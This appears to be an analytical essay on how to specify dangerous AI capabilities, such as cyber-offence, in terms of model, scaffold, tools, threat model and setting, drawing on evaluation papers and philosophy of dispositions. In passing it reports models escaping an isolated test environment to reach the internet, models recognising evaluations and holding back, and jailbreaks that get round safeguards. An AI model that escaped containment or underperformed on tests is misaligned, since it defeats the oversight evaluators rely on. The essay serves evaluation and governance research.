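# Specifying dangerous AI capabilities that depend on tools, users and deployment

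## What a claim about a dangerous capability has to state

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is an AI ability that could lead to severe harm if someone misused it or if the AI itself applied it badly. The standard example is breaking into computer networks; others are helping to build biological weapons and manipulating people in conversation. AI companies and government institutes test for these abilities, often before a release, and use the results to help decide who gets access to what. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave these tests their usual name, "dangerous capability evaluations", and described their role in a wider scheme for governing AI.

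The scheme separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. Testers look for the ability in a dangerous capability evaluation, and for a tendency to put abilities to harmful use in an "alignment evaluation". A model can easily have the ability without being inclined to cause harm on its own, as when it writes malware because a criminal asks it to. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm (such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), assuming that a user or the model itself has the wrong aims. That assumption covers intentions but not tools, money or the target's defences, which also strongly affect whether the model could cause such harm.

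### What one sentence leaves open

The claim "this model can carry out a cyberattack" could describe a chatbot that explains a known software flaw to a student, or a program that breaks into a company's network overnight without help. A cyberattack also involves several skills, and a model could be excellent at finding vulnerabilities but very poor at evading detection. Under cyber-offence, Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities covers finding vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection by both people and software.

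Suppose the attack itself is clear. A reader of the sentence still cannot tell:

- Which version of the model. A company may hold one version that refuses harmful requests, another without the refusals, and several more with extra training for particular jobs.
- Which tools it has. A model that can only return text may write a working exploit, but something or someone else has to run it.
- What computing budget it has, meaning how much computation it may spend on one task. The usual unit is the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. A system that gives up after a few thousand tokens and one that can keep trying for days are different opponents.
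- Who directs it. An expert notices when the model has gone down a dead end and steers it back; a beginner may not.
- Against what target. A practice server with old software and nobody watching is much easier than a network with current software and a security team.
- How often it succeeds. One success in fifty attempts is plenty for an attacker who can retry for free, and close to useless for one who gets caught at the first failure.
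- Compared with what. If free software already does the same job, the model has added little.

A claim that answers all seven questions might read as follows, with invented figures: "The version of the model without trained refusals took control of a simulated office network of 20 machines in 6 of 10 attempts. It had a command line, 50 million tokens per attempt and no human help after the first instruction. Nobody was defending the network. The company's previous model never succeeded." This is less dramatic than the original claim, but another team could check it. Readers are also unlikely to mistake it for a prediction about a well-defended bank, because it states that the network was undefended.

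Carter Musheno gives a similar list in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introductory essay published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He wants evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and the bottleneck that the model removes. He also wants them to state the resulting change in speed, scale or required expertise, the human and physical obstacles that remain, and whether defenders gain from the same ability. He compares this to a ladder with some rungs already in place. A state weapons programme and a lone beginner start with different resources, so the same model may supply everything one of them still lacks and leave the other far short. The essay offers no measurements of its own to support the list, but the point about actors doesn't need any, because different actors lack different things.

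*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for company reports on chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives to one another, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under the standard, companies should state the exact model version, the protections active during the test, the threat the test relates to, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and a human baseline or some other point of comparison. The criteria correspond to most of the seven gaps above but not to the target's defences, understandably, since the standard covers question-and-answer tests, which involve no defenders. The standard concerns only the quality of reporting, so a company could meet it in full with a poor test.

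### The basic terms

A *model* is the set of numbers that training produced (its parameters) together with the computational layout that uses them to turn an input into an output (its architecture). The model behind a chatbot, for example, is a file of numbers plus the specification for running it, and it does nothing on its own.

A *system* is a model plus the components that let it take inputs and act. A chat website, for example, combines a model with standing instructions (the "system prompt") and perhaps a search tool or a filter that blocks certain answers. One component that matters a great deal for cyberattacks is the *scaffold*, the software that calls the model repeatedly, passes it results and lets it use tools. A simple scaffold prompts the model for a command, runs it on a computer, feeds the output back, and repeats until the model indicates that it has finished.

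The *setting* is everything outside the system that affects the outcome, including users, targets, permissions, defences and available resources. If an operator uses an attack system first against a practice server and then against a bank whose staff can disconnect an infected machine, only the setting has changed.

An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity that a system can use to affect the world, such as internet access, a stolen password or an account with money in it. Testers do not always know which affordances a system has. CSIS, citing OpenAI's disclosure, reports that in July 2026 models in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and gained internet access, so a test report that listed "no internet access" as a condition would have been wrong.

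A *capability* is what a model or system would reliably achieve at a task under stated conditions. For example, an attack system has a capability with respect to a certain kind of practice network if it breaks into nine of every ten such networks whenever an operator sets it to the task. A *propensity* is a tendency to do one thing rather than another among those the system is capable of. If the same system is given a job that requires a file it has no permission to open, it may stop and report the problem, or it may break in. Which of these it usually does is a matter of propensity. The distinction is not always clear. The European Union's code for the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists "lack of performance reliability" under propensities, although reliability is also a large part of what people mean by being able to do something.

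*Elicitation* is prompting, equipping or fine-tuning a model (giving it further training) so that a test shows what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. Its parameters had not changed. If testers had run the same tasks earlier and reported a failure, that failure would have been partly due to their prompts. Every negative result in this field is somewhat ambiguous for the same reason.

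A *safeguard* is a measure that limits what users can get from a model, such as a trained refusal, a filter on the outputs, or access for approved customers only. Trained refusals are also propensities, so Shevlane and colleagues include resistance to malicious users among the things an alignment evaluation should look for. A refusal during a test is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could have done the task. McCaslin and colleagues warn about companies that report only results with the safeguards on. Those results make a model look less dangerous than it might prove after release, once users discover "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get around the safeguards.

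A *threat model* describes who would cause the harm, by what steps, with what resources and against what defences. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for measuring several dangerous capabilities within one framework, treats a threat model as necessary for defining "dangerous capability". The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives a useful example of how specific a threat model should be. It describes a non-state attacker roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, who spends several months and up to one million euros on a single operation. The attacker has serious attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This example covers the actor and the resources, but a full threat model would also include the steps of the attack and the target's defences.

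### Where the model ends and the system begins

The sentence was about "this model", and official documents do not agree on what that refers to. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, collected over 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations, and screened 896 academic records, keeping 37. They found the definitions often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly on the boundary between "model" and "system". Definitions of "AI system" and related terms were about twice as common as definitions of "AI model" (83 against 43), and the model definitions often described a model only as part of a system.

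Much of the confusion can be traced to documents of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, from which most of the official definitions descend. In the OECD's 2019 framework, a model was a representation of the system's environment. The 2022 version merged this with the logic that turns inputs into decisions. Sun and colleagues find that by 2024 one OECD document described the model in several conflicting ways, including as a component, a representation and an input-output function. The difference matters greatly for a claim about cyberattacks, because a model in the 2019 sense could not attack anything without the logic that turns inputs into actions, which makes up most of the attacker.

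One proposal, limited to AI built on neural networks, defines a model narrowly as "trained parameters and their architecture". A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. A component of the system counts as part of a model if it consists of trained parameters. The model therefore includes the main weights and any fine-tuning adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers attach to a finished model. System prompts, databases that the system searches, settings for the randomness of the output, memory stores and tools belong to the system but not to the model.

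It is hard to say whether filters belong to the model or the system, because many are themselves trained classifiers with their own parameters. Sun and colleagues first count filters as part of the model "in some cases", but later treat output filters as system components without qualification. The later answer seems better, since one can regard a trained filter as a second model inside the same system.

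The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* uses "model" more broadly, so that one model can have many versions with different tools or safeguards. Adding a web browser creates a new version of the model under the code, whereas the narrow definition treats it as a change to the system only. The broad term suits the code's aim of making companies answer for the risk from all the relevant versions together. Neither usage is wrong, but two people who both say "the model can do it" may be making different claims. The narrow usage is better for experiments because, when two tests use the same parameters but different tools, we can simply say that the model stayed the same.

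Companies have moved toward documenting whole systems, not just models. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7, according to Sun and colleagues. Google DeepMind kept the title "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, but the document also describes product-level safety filtering. Legal responsibility can also depend on whether a behaviour is attributed to the model or to the system built around it. A Shanghai court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because system-level components they had added had elicited the material.

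### Testing one configuration and releasing others

These distinctions matter because a test covers one or a few configurations, and a company uses it to decide about many more. Signatories of the European code commit to using a risk determination, informed by model evaluations, to decide whether to develop a model further, put it on the market or use it (*Code of Practice*, 2025, unofficial web edition). The European Commission notes that the safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. After the decision, customers connect the model to their own software, and the company adds tools.

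An appendix in Shevlane and colleagues describes how deployments can vary, including in the number of users, how many actions the system may take in sequence, whether it can browse the web, make telephone calls, run code or control robots, whether users can fine-tune it, and how closely the provider watches the outputs. They recommend testing models with and without external tools and filters, and again before an update that could increase risk, such as wider access to tools.

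A test can mislead in either direction if its conditions differ from those of deployment. If testers withhold a command line that customers will later supply, the result understates the danger. If they use an undefended practice network, a high score may overstate the danger to a real company. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that the value of such tests depends on whether the abilities carry over to the relevant environments, tools and permissions. It adds that several moderate abilities may combine into effective action in a suitable workflow, so middling scores on separate tests are weak evidence of safety.

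The European *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* has a partial remedy. Signatories commit to matching the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model and the expected context of use, with equivalent scaffolds or tools. Evaluators also get access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This seems about right as far as it goes, but it covers only the uses a company expects. A company can match the products it is planning and the uses it knows of for similar models, but not a tool that somebody builds next year. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model might one day use other, later models as tools.

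Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release about a report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A model that holds back during a test will look less capable than it is, even if the testers set up every tool and permission correctly.

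Comparing results across companies is harder still. *FUSE* describes the existing tests as specific to one vendor, limited to one capability, or reported in ways that do not combine into a single profile. Tests with the same name can also differ. OpenAI tested its model o3 on a version of ProtocolQA, a published biology benchmark, that it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but outsiders can understand it only if the company documents it well.

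### The kinds of evidence

How much of a capability comes from a model's parameters, and how much from everything around them, is partly a question about words. Conceptual analysis can clarify what it would mean for the capability to belong to the model, the system or the setting, but it cannot show what any given system will do. To find that out, researchers can hold the parameters fixed, change the tools or the computing budget, and measure how much the score changes. Such tests still have gaps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studied how scaffolds and question formats change measured safety, names weapons knowledge, cyber-offence and deceptive alignment (a model feigning good behaviour) as the most urgent areas in which to extend its method.

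Some trials give one group of people the AI and a comparable group only an alternative, such as internet search. These trials provide evidence about who directs the system and what it adds to the alternatives. Other researchers vary the safeguards, the permissions or the target's defences. Records of deployed systems and of incidents come from real settings, but they have no control group and often include few details about the tools and budget involved. The wording of company thresholds and laws shows which of these conditions people wrote down when they had to act on what a system can do, though it is not evidence of the capability itself.

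## Conceptual analysis: does the capability belong to the model, the system or the setting?

Suppose an operator connects a model to a command line, and the resulting system breaks into a practice network. The operator then disconnects the command line and the break-ins stop, although the model's parameters have not changed. One could say that the model still has the capability but lacks the means to use it. One could also say that the capability belonged to the combined system, so the model alone does not have it. A third option is that the capability also depended on the practice network, which had old software and no security staff. The choice affects how far a test result still applies after a company changes the tools. Philosophers have debated a similar question about human abilities for more than a century, and some of their distinctions apply well here.

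### When a model has a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, analyse claims of the form "M is able to do X", where M refers only to the model's parameters and architecture. They assign everything else that a test needs to the "background conditions", including the prompt, the method for choosing output tokens, and any software that runs the model's code. They concede that this boundary is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that a component which stays the same in every evaluation may count as part of the model, and they think a very complex scaffold may amount to a new model.

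Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A tester has to choose some vases and decide what counts as a right answer. If the vases come from a different dynasty, even a high score is weaker evidence that Kevin can identify Ming vases. Likewise, a high benchmark score is weaker evidence that a model can do the work people will give it if the benchmark is unlike that work.

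Reliability is one of three requirements that Harding and Sharadin set for an account of capabilities, since someone may make a single good vase by luck. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a working exploit, but hardly anyone would say it can write exploits. How much reliability to require depends on the capability, and for some harmful ones a single success may be enough to cause concern.

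They also require a distinction between competence and performance. A model does not lose an ability when a tester writes a bad prompt, just as Kevin does not lose his skill when the lighting is bad. Together with the reliability requirement, this suggests a simple definition, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners implicitly hold this view.

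They reject it because a model can also succeed by coincidence. Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by how worn they look. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that it largely relied on shallow cues, such as how many words the two sentences shared. Its performance dropped on items where those cues led to the wrong answer. A cyber test has the same weakness if the training data included a published solution to the practice network.

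So Harding and Sharadin add a condition. They say that a model M is "trying" to do X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. They use the word for convenience and do not assume that the model has a will. On their account, M can do X if and only if, under at least one set of background conditions, it is reliably true across the test items that if M tries to do X, it succeeds.

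A tester can check whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the input. The output should change when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. For example, a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt also contained an instruction to answer 57 to everything, the answer would stay at 57 when the numbers changed, and the tester would conclude that the model was repeating a number and not adding.

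In the full procedure, the tester runs many items under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and measures the success rate among the rest. If the rate is reliably high under at least one set of conditions, the model has the ability. Refusals therefore don't count as failures, which fits the practice of testing versions without safeguards. The result means little if the tester had to discard nearly all the outputs.

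Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the check cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and that for some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter. The check also seems hard to apply to long attacks. A different software version on one machine can change the entire best course of action, so it is unclear which outputs should stay the same.

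### Abilities that a deployment blocks

The definition requires success under at least one set of background conditions, which customers may never encounter. Harding and Sharadin call this a generic ability. To test for a deployment-specific ability, the tester uses the kind of requests the deployment will receive and holds fixed whatever users cannot change. On a chat website, the tester can then usually vary only the prompt.

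A specific ability can exist without the generic one. If an auctioneer happens to receive only vases that Kevin has memorised, Kevin can spot the forgeries among them, although he can't detect forgeries in general.

The reverse case matters more for safety. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that blocks every output that would amount to doing X, so the model and filter together cannot do X. They argue that the model keeps its generic ability to do X and lacks only the deployment-specific one, because the filter "masks" the ability without removing it. Real filters make mistakes, but assuming a perfect one separates the question of whether the ability belongs to the model or the system from the question of how often filters fail.

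This verdict seems right because the two claims support different predictions. We can use "the system cannot do X" to predict what users of the website will get, and "the model can do X" to predict what would happen if the company switched off the filter or a thief ran a copy of the parameters without it.

Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, discusses a close human parallel. Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair and watches a child drown. He can swim, but he cannot save the child. Following J. L. Austin, Kittle separates three meanings of "can": having the ability, having the opportunity, and having both. Philosophers typically treat ability in the first sense as intrinsic, meaning that it depends only on what the person is like in themselves. Ability in the combined sense is extrinsic, meaning that it also depends on the surroundings.

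It is harder to say whether a model has a capability when the obstacle is in its parameters. Companies train models to refuse by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks, and leaves its success rate when it does attempt them roughly unchanged. They point out that a little further training removes the tendency to refuse. But if refusal training worked so well that no prompt ever produced an attempt, we would probably say the capability was gone, although it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

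Kittle describes a well-known version of this problem, which the philosopher Keith Lehrer published in 1968. In Lehrer's example, Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy and cannot try to take a piece from a bowl. If he tried, he would succeed, so a definition based on trying wrongly implies that he is able to take one. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment, borrowed from Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that some action be practically available to the model and lead to X if the model tried it. Kittle argues that Lehrer's objection still applies to Mandelkern and colleagues' version.

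For dangerous capabilities, it may be better to measure how hard an ability is to elicit than to insist on a yes or no answer about whether the model has it. Harding and Sharadin mention that the amount of computation needed to bring out an ability by fine-tuning could serve as such a measure. Knowing that an attacker could restore an ability with an hour of training is more useful to a company than a ruling on whether the ability still exists.

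### What a system could do with other affordances

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, starts from the system and defines three kinds of capability according to which affordances, such as tools, the system is allowed.

A system's *absolute capabilities* are all the behaviours it could show given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot saved in cold storage is still absolutely capable of chatting, although it can't chat until someone loads and runs it. A system's *contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A system without internet access may be absolutely capable of browsing the web, but it is not contextually capable of doing so.

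*Reachable capabilities* include the contextual ones, plus whatever the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its current situation. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which may be unable to add two six-digit numbers unaided. If it can browse the web, it could find an online calculator, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability. This category is useful because systems sometimes acquire affordances that nobody meant to give them, as happened when OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026.

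Under the definition, addition is an absolute capability of GPT-4, because a calculator is a hypothetical affordance and GPT-4 could produce correct sums with one. If we instead said that the model only operates the calculator and the calculator does the adding, six-digit addition would not be a reachable capability either, which would contradict Sharkey and colleagues' own example.

More powerful tools make the problem worse. Imagine a program that breaks into any bank when it receives the letter "y". Given this affordance, every system that can output a "y", however weak, has the absolute capability to rob banks. Sharkey and colleagues cannot intend this, since they expect absolute capabilities to grow during training, which would be impossible if every system already had them all.

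A natural repair is to allow affordances through which a system can act, such as a command line, and exclude those that do the task for it. The line between them isn't sharp, because a search engine, a library of published exploits and a password cracker all do some of the task. Extending Harding and Sharadin's check gives a partial answer. Suppose the calculator is rigged to return 58 for 23 + 34. If the system reports 58, its answer depended on the calculator's output rather than on the numbers being added, so the model was copying. If the system reports 57 instead, something other than the calculator was keeping track of the sum.

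The same problem affects the boundary between a system and its affordances. Sharkey and colleagues count scaffolding prompts as part of the system, but they also list scaffolding among the things that determine a system's affordances. The classification matters because, on their account, changing the system can change its absolute capabilities, but adding affordances never does. In one of their examples, a model with no capability for cyberattacks may show one after somebody puts the manual for attack software into its system prompt. In their terms, this creates a new system with greater absolute capabilities. Harding and Sharadin would describe it as the same model under better background conditions, and would conclude that the model was capable all along, provided that it succeeds reliably and not by coincidence.

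These problems don't much weaken Sharkey and colleagues' main recommendation that developers should have their plans to expand a system's affordances audited. Such expansions include adding users or tools, weakening guardrails and publicly releasing the parameters. An auditor can assess what the system could do with a particular new tool without first determining what it could do with every conceivable tool.

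### Scoring a model by its best system

Developers usually try several prompts and settings before they publish a test result. The score that they give for a model is therefore roughly the score of the best system that they managed to build on it. This suggests a general formula:

$$C(m) = \max_{s \in S(m)} \varphi(s)$$

Here $m$ is a model, $S(m)$ is the set of systems that contain it, $\varphi(s)$ is the score of system $s$ on the task, and $C(m)$ is the resulting score for the model. Harding and Sharadin similarly recommend comparing models by their results under the conditions in which each does best. The formula suits dangerous capabilities particularly well because a capable attacker will also look for the system that works best.

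$C(m)$ becomes trivial if $S(m)$ has no limits. Let $t$ be a program that completes the task every time without any AI. For any model $m$, we can build a system that contains $m$ but only runs $t$. This system scores 100%, so $C(m)$ is 100% for every model, including UNIFORM. Mathematics tests avoid this problem by banning calculators, which amounts to limiting $S(m)$ to suit the purpose of the test.

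For dangerous capabilities, a threat model is the obvious way to choose which systems to consider. $S(m)$ is replaced with $S_T(m)$, the systems that the actor in threat model $T$ could build and run with the available money, skill, time and tools. The attacker in the European code, with the skills of ten professionals, could build an elaborate scaffold, while a beginner may only be able to use the chat website. The same model then has two scores, which seems correct because it poses a different danger in each case.

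Limiting $S(m)$ in this way has three costs:

- The score can rise when a stranger publishes a better tool, although nobody has touched the model. That is fine for deciding what to release this month, but awkward for anyone who wanted a fixed property of the parameters.
- No one can test every system in $S_T(m)$. If testers build twenty systems, a better one may exist that they never thought of, so a low score is only weak reassurance. There is also an error in the other direction. The highest of twenty noisy results is probably somewhat lucky, so testers should run the winning system again on new tasks.
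- The actor may already own tools that work. If ten professionals would break in half of the time without AI, the formula credits the model with at least 50%.

To deal with prior tools, one can subtract what the actor could achieve without the model:

$$D_T(m) = \max_{s \in S_T(m)} \varphi(s) \; - \max_{s \in S_T(\varnothing)} \varphi(s)$$

$S_T(\varnothing)$ is the set of setups that the same actor could build without the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, recommend a similar comparison. They call it "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to the risk from existing models and non-AI technology. They reported that open models posed a low marginal risk in automated vulnerability detection and a substantial one in non-consensual intimate imagery. They made that judgement in early 2024, and models have changed greatly since. Uplift trials make the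 same kind of comparison between people who have access to a model and people who don't.

The order of the operations matters. Suppose an attacker owns two toolkits, with these invented success rates:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Old toolkit | 10% | 70% |
| New toolkit | 85% | 90% |

Someone who tests only the old toolkit will find a gain of 60 percentage points. But the attacker would use the new toolkit with or without the model, so the model adds only 5 points. The formula gives 5 because it subtracts the result of the best setup without the model from the result of the best setup with it.

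"Without the model" is also ambiguous. A scaffold does nothing on its own, so a tester has to replace the model with something else, perhaps a fixed script, a human expert or last year's model. Using last year's model every time is risky because a large total gain can look like a series of small ones. If five releases each add 10 points, each comparison shows only a 10-point gain, although the total is 50.

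A report should therefore give $C_T(m)$ alongside the difference, $D_T(m)$, because the two inform different decisions. $C_T(m)$ measures how well the actor would do with the model, and $D_T(m)$ measures how much of that the company could prevent by withholding the model.

### When the model and the tool need each other

Subtraction shows what one part adds when everything else is already in place. It does not show how to divide the credit between the parts. Take a model and a tool that scans networks and runs commands, and suppose that a tester measures how often each combination takes over a practice network (the figures are again invented):

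| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 0% | 0% |
| With the model | 5% | 60% |

Alone, the model adds 5 points and the tool adds nothing. If their contributions simply added up, the two together would succeed 5% of the time. They actually succeed 60% of the time, and the difference is the interaction:

$$60 - 5 - 0 + 0 = 55$$

The credit the model gets for the system's 60% success rate depends on which part the tester starts with. If the tester starts with the tool, adding the model raises success from 0% to 60%, and the model seems responsible for all of it. If the tester starts with the model, which succeeds 5% of the time alone, the tool adds the other 55 points. The final system is the same either way, so the order of assembly can't determine how to divide the credit. Removing parts doesn't settle it either, because removing the model lowers success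 by 60 points and removing the tool lowers it by 55, and those losses add up to 115 points when the system only had 60.

The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing such a total, averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. It assigns 32.5 points to the model and 27.5 to the tool. These add up to the total only because the method splits the interaction in half by rule, and the experiment provides no evidence that half of it belongs to the model.

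The table does support the conditional claim that, given this tool, the model raises success from 0% to 60%. To make that claim, a tester needs the results without the model. If a report gave only the 60% figure, readers couldn't rule out that the tool does everything by itself. Reporting only the 5% figure would make the model look almost harmless.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves an all-or-nothing version of this point. Spera represents a setup as a collection of "capabilities", which here include tools, software services and human help. Rules determine which further capabilities become available, and a rule may require several capabilities at once. Suppose one agent has $u_1$, another has $u_2$, and a rule produces a forbidden result $f$ only when both are present. Each agent passes a safety check by itself, but together they can reach $f$. Checking components one by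 one therefore cannot guarantee the safety of the whole when such rules exist.

The proof is sound, but its result is modest. Spera calls the counterexample intentionally minimal and notes that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks and found joint requirements of this kind in 42.6% of them. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often harmful combinations occur. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the methods. This is a reason for some caution about claims that the methods are needed in practice, but not about the proof.

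### The case for relational capabilities and the case for intrinsic ones

Philosophers would class capabilities as dispositions, which are properties, such as fragility, that appear only in the right circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "ability" and "capability" among the many names for dispositions. Philosophers disagree about whether a disposition always belongs to one object by itself.

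Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that an object can have one while a perfect duplicate of it lacks it. For example, a key loses the power to open a door when a locksmith changes the lock, although the key itself has not changed. This test is unusually easy to apply to models because anyone with the model's weights can make a perfect duplicate. If one copy has a command line and a route into an old network, and the other can only exchange text with a user, only the first is able to take over that network.

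Other philosophers, including David Lewis, hold that all dispositions are intrinsic. Park, in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, replies to McKitrick with a simpler definition, on which an object has a disposition if, under a certain condition, it would interact with another object in a certain manner. This suggests that the key keeps its disposition after the lock is gone, because it would still open a lock of the right shape if inserted in one. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis discusses paired dispositions, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and produce the response jointly. A key and its lock are such a pair, and arguably so are a model and a tool.

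Some of this disagreement is about how much detail to include when describing an ability. Kittle points out that an ability can include almost any amount. For example, Dina may be able to drive a minibus, to drive it along narrow, icy roads, or to do so with one hand. Similarly, whether a model is "able to take over the office network" depends on what the office does with its network. Whether it is "able to take over an undefended network of 20 machines, given a command line and 50 million tokens" does not, because the conditions are now part of the ability. A model could have that ability even while it is stored and not running. Spelling out the conditions therefore turns a relational claim into one that can be true of the model alone, although it makes the description much longer.

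Affordance theory offers another argument for the relational view. The psychologist James Gibson coined "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, so the term refers to both. AI researchers use it more loosely, sometimes for the resource alone. *Towards a Logic of Affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) defines an affordance as a possibility for action that arises from an actor, an object and an environment together. Dunking a basketball, for example, requires a tall and agile player, a suitable ball and a court with a hoop. An attack similarly requires a capable system, an exploitable flaw and a network that contains it.

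However, this supports the relational view of opportunities better than the relational view of abilities, because the player's height and agility are properties of the player. Anthony Chemero, whom Gruszczyński and colleagues quote, defines affordances as relations between an organism's abilities and features of its environment, which assumes that the organism already has abilities of its own.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) applies the relational view to test results, treating each result as a fact about a combination of the model, the software around it, the environment, and the user or institution that gives it authority. Changing the available commands or how the system receives feedback can alter the outcome even when the weights stay the same. Treating results this way is a good rule for reports, but it doesn't explain why the same model often does well in many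 different combinations.

The case for intrinsic capabilities is that a model's parameters help explain its performance. If an engineer moves the parameters to a new scaffold and most of the performance is preserved, something about the parameters must account for it. If performance collapses when the engineer keeps the scaffold but puts in a weaker model, that supports the same conclusion. *Capabilities* (2024), a study of how to classify capabilities, gives the example of a student who learns to program in C++. She could lose this capability only through some physical change in her brain, so taking away her computer would not remove it. By analogy, taking away the command line does not remove a capability from a model.

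The intrinsic view also fits the risk of theft. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that developers track every copy of the weights of highly capable systems. A thief who copies the weights does not get the developer's filters, tools or customers, so the recommendation only makes sense if there is something dangerous in the weights themselves.

An intrinsic capability can belong to several components jointly. *Capabilities* also uses the example of the Rafah Crossing, on the border between Gaza and Egypt. The site cannot have the capability to let people through or stop them, but the fences, gates and armed guards can have it together. The same reasoning applies to the model and the tool in the two-by-two example. They jointly have the ability to take over networks of that kind 60% of the time, and a thief would have to copy both to get it.

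The 60% seems best read as a measurement of a system in a particular setting. Crediting the model alone requires a further claim, such as that the same parameters would do about as well with other tools of similar quality. That claim may well be true, but a test with one tool is poor evidence for it.

### Does the argument about safety extend to capability?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mainly concerns misuse and depends on what information the model has. It is narrower than their title, which could suggest that nothing about danger belongs to the model. A phishing email may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open a link. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harm lies in the linked page, which the model never sees. A developer could therefore prevent the model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all.

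Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are ordinary questions about laboratory work. The argument also applies to disinformation. They cite research which found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

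They allow a few exceptions, including child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model needs no context to refuse to generate it. Their original list also included non-consensual intimate imagery, but they removed it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured has consented. They add that a blanket refusal to generate nudes may still be worthwhile, because users lose much less from it than from a refusal to write emails.

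In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) objects to the general slogan that AI safety is not a model property, arguing that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the system or its deployment. This is reasonable, but it concerns where to put a safeguard. A safeguard can work well even if it isn't located where the property it protects is, just as a lock on a garage makes a car harder to steal.

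The argument from missing context does not apply to capability in the sense of success at a task. The model lacks the facts that determine whether an email is phishing, but it does not need them to write a persuasive email to a particular person. Narayanan and Kapoor report that language models wrote such emails in their own small-scale tests. Their argument relies on this capability, because it assumes that the model can write the email and that the context determines whether the email is harmful.

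It does carry over when the description of the capability includes the harm. Whether a system is "able to steal passwords from this company" depends on the company's email scanner, its staff and what someone puts behind the link. Official lists of dangerous capabilities describe many abilities this way, such as carrying out a cyberattack or manipulating people. For these, the setting affects both whether the system succeeds and whether its success does any damage. A developer could find that a model writes excellent emails and still know very little about how many passwords an attacker would get.

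The argument is also somewhat weaker for systems that carry out a whole attack. A model that writes one email has no access to the page behind the link, but a system that writes the email, builds the page and collects the passwords has most of the evidence in its own records. Some context can still be missing, because an attacker can split the work between several systems or claim that the company ordered a security test.

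## Experiments that keep the model and change its tools

To find out how much a tool contributes, researchers can keep the model and the tasks fixed, change the tool or the scaffold, and compare success rates. However, they can easily change something else by accident. If the new scaffold gets twenty attempts per task and the old one got a single attempt, some of the gain comes from the extra attempts. Scores also vary by chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test on 15 retail customer-service tasks, in which changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 percentage points. But rerunning a different combination of model and scaffold, with nothing changed, moved its score by 13 points. One run on 15 tasks is therefore not enough to measure a scaffold's effect reliably.

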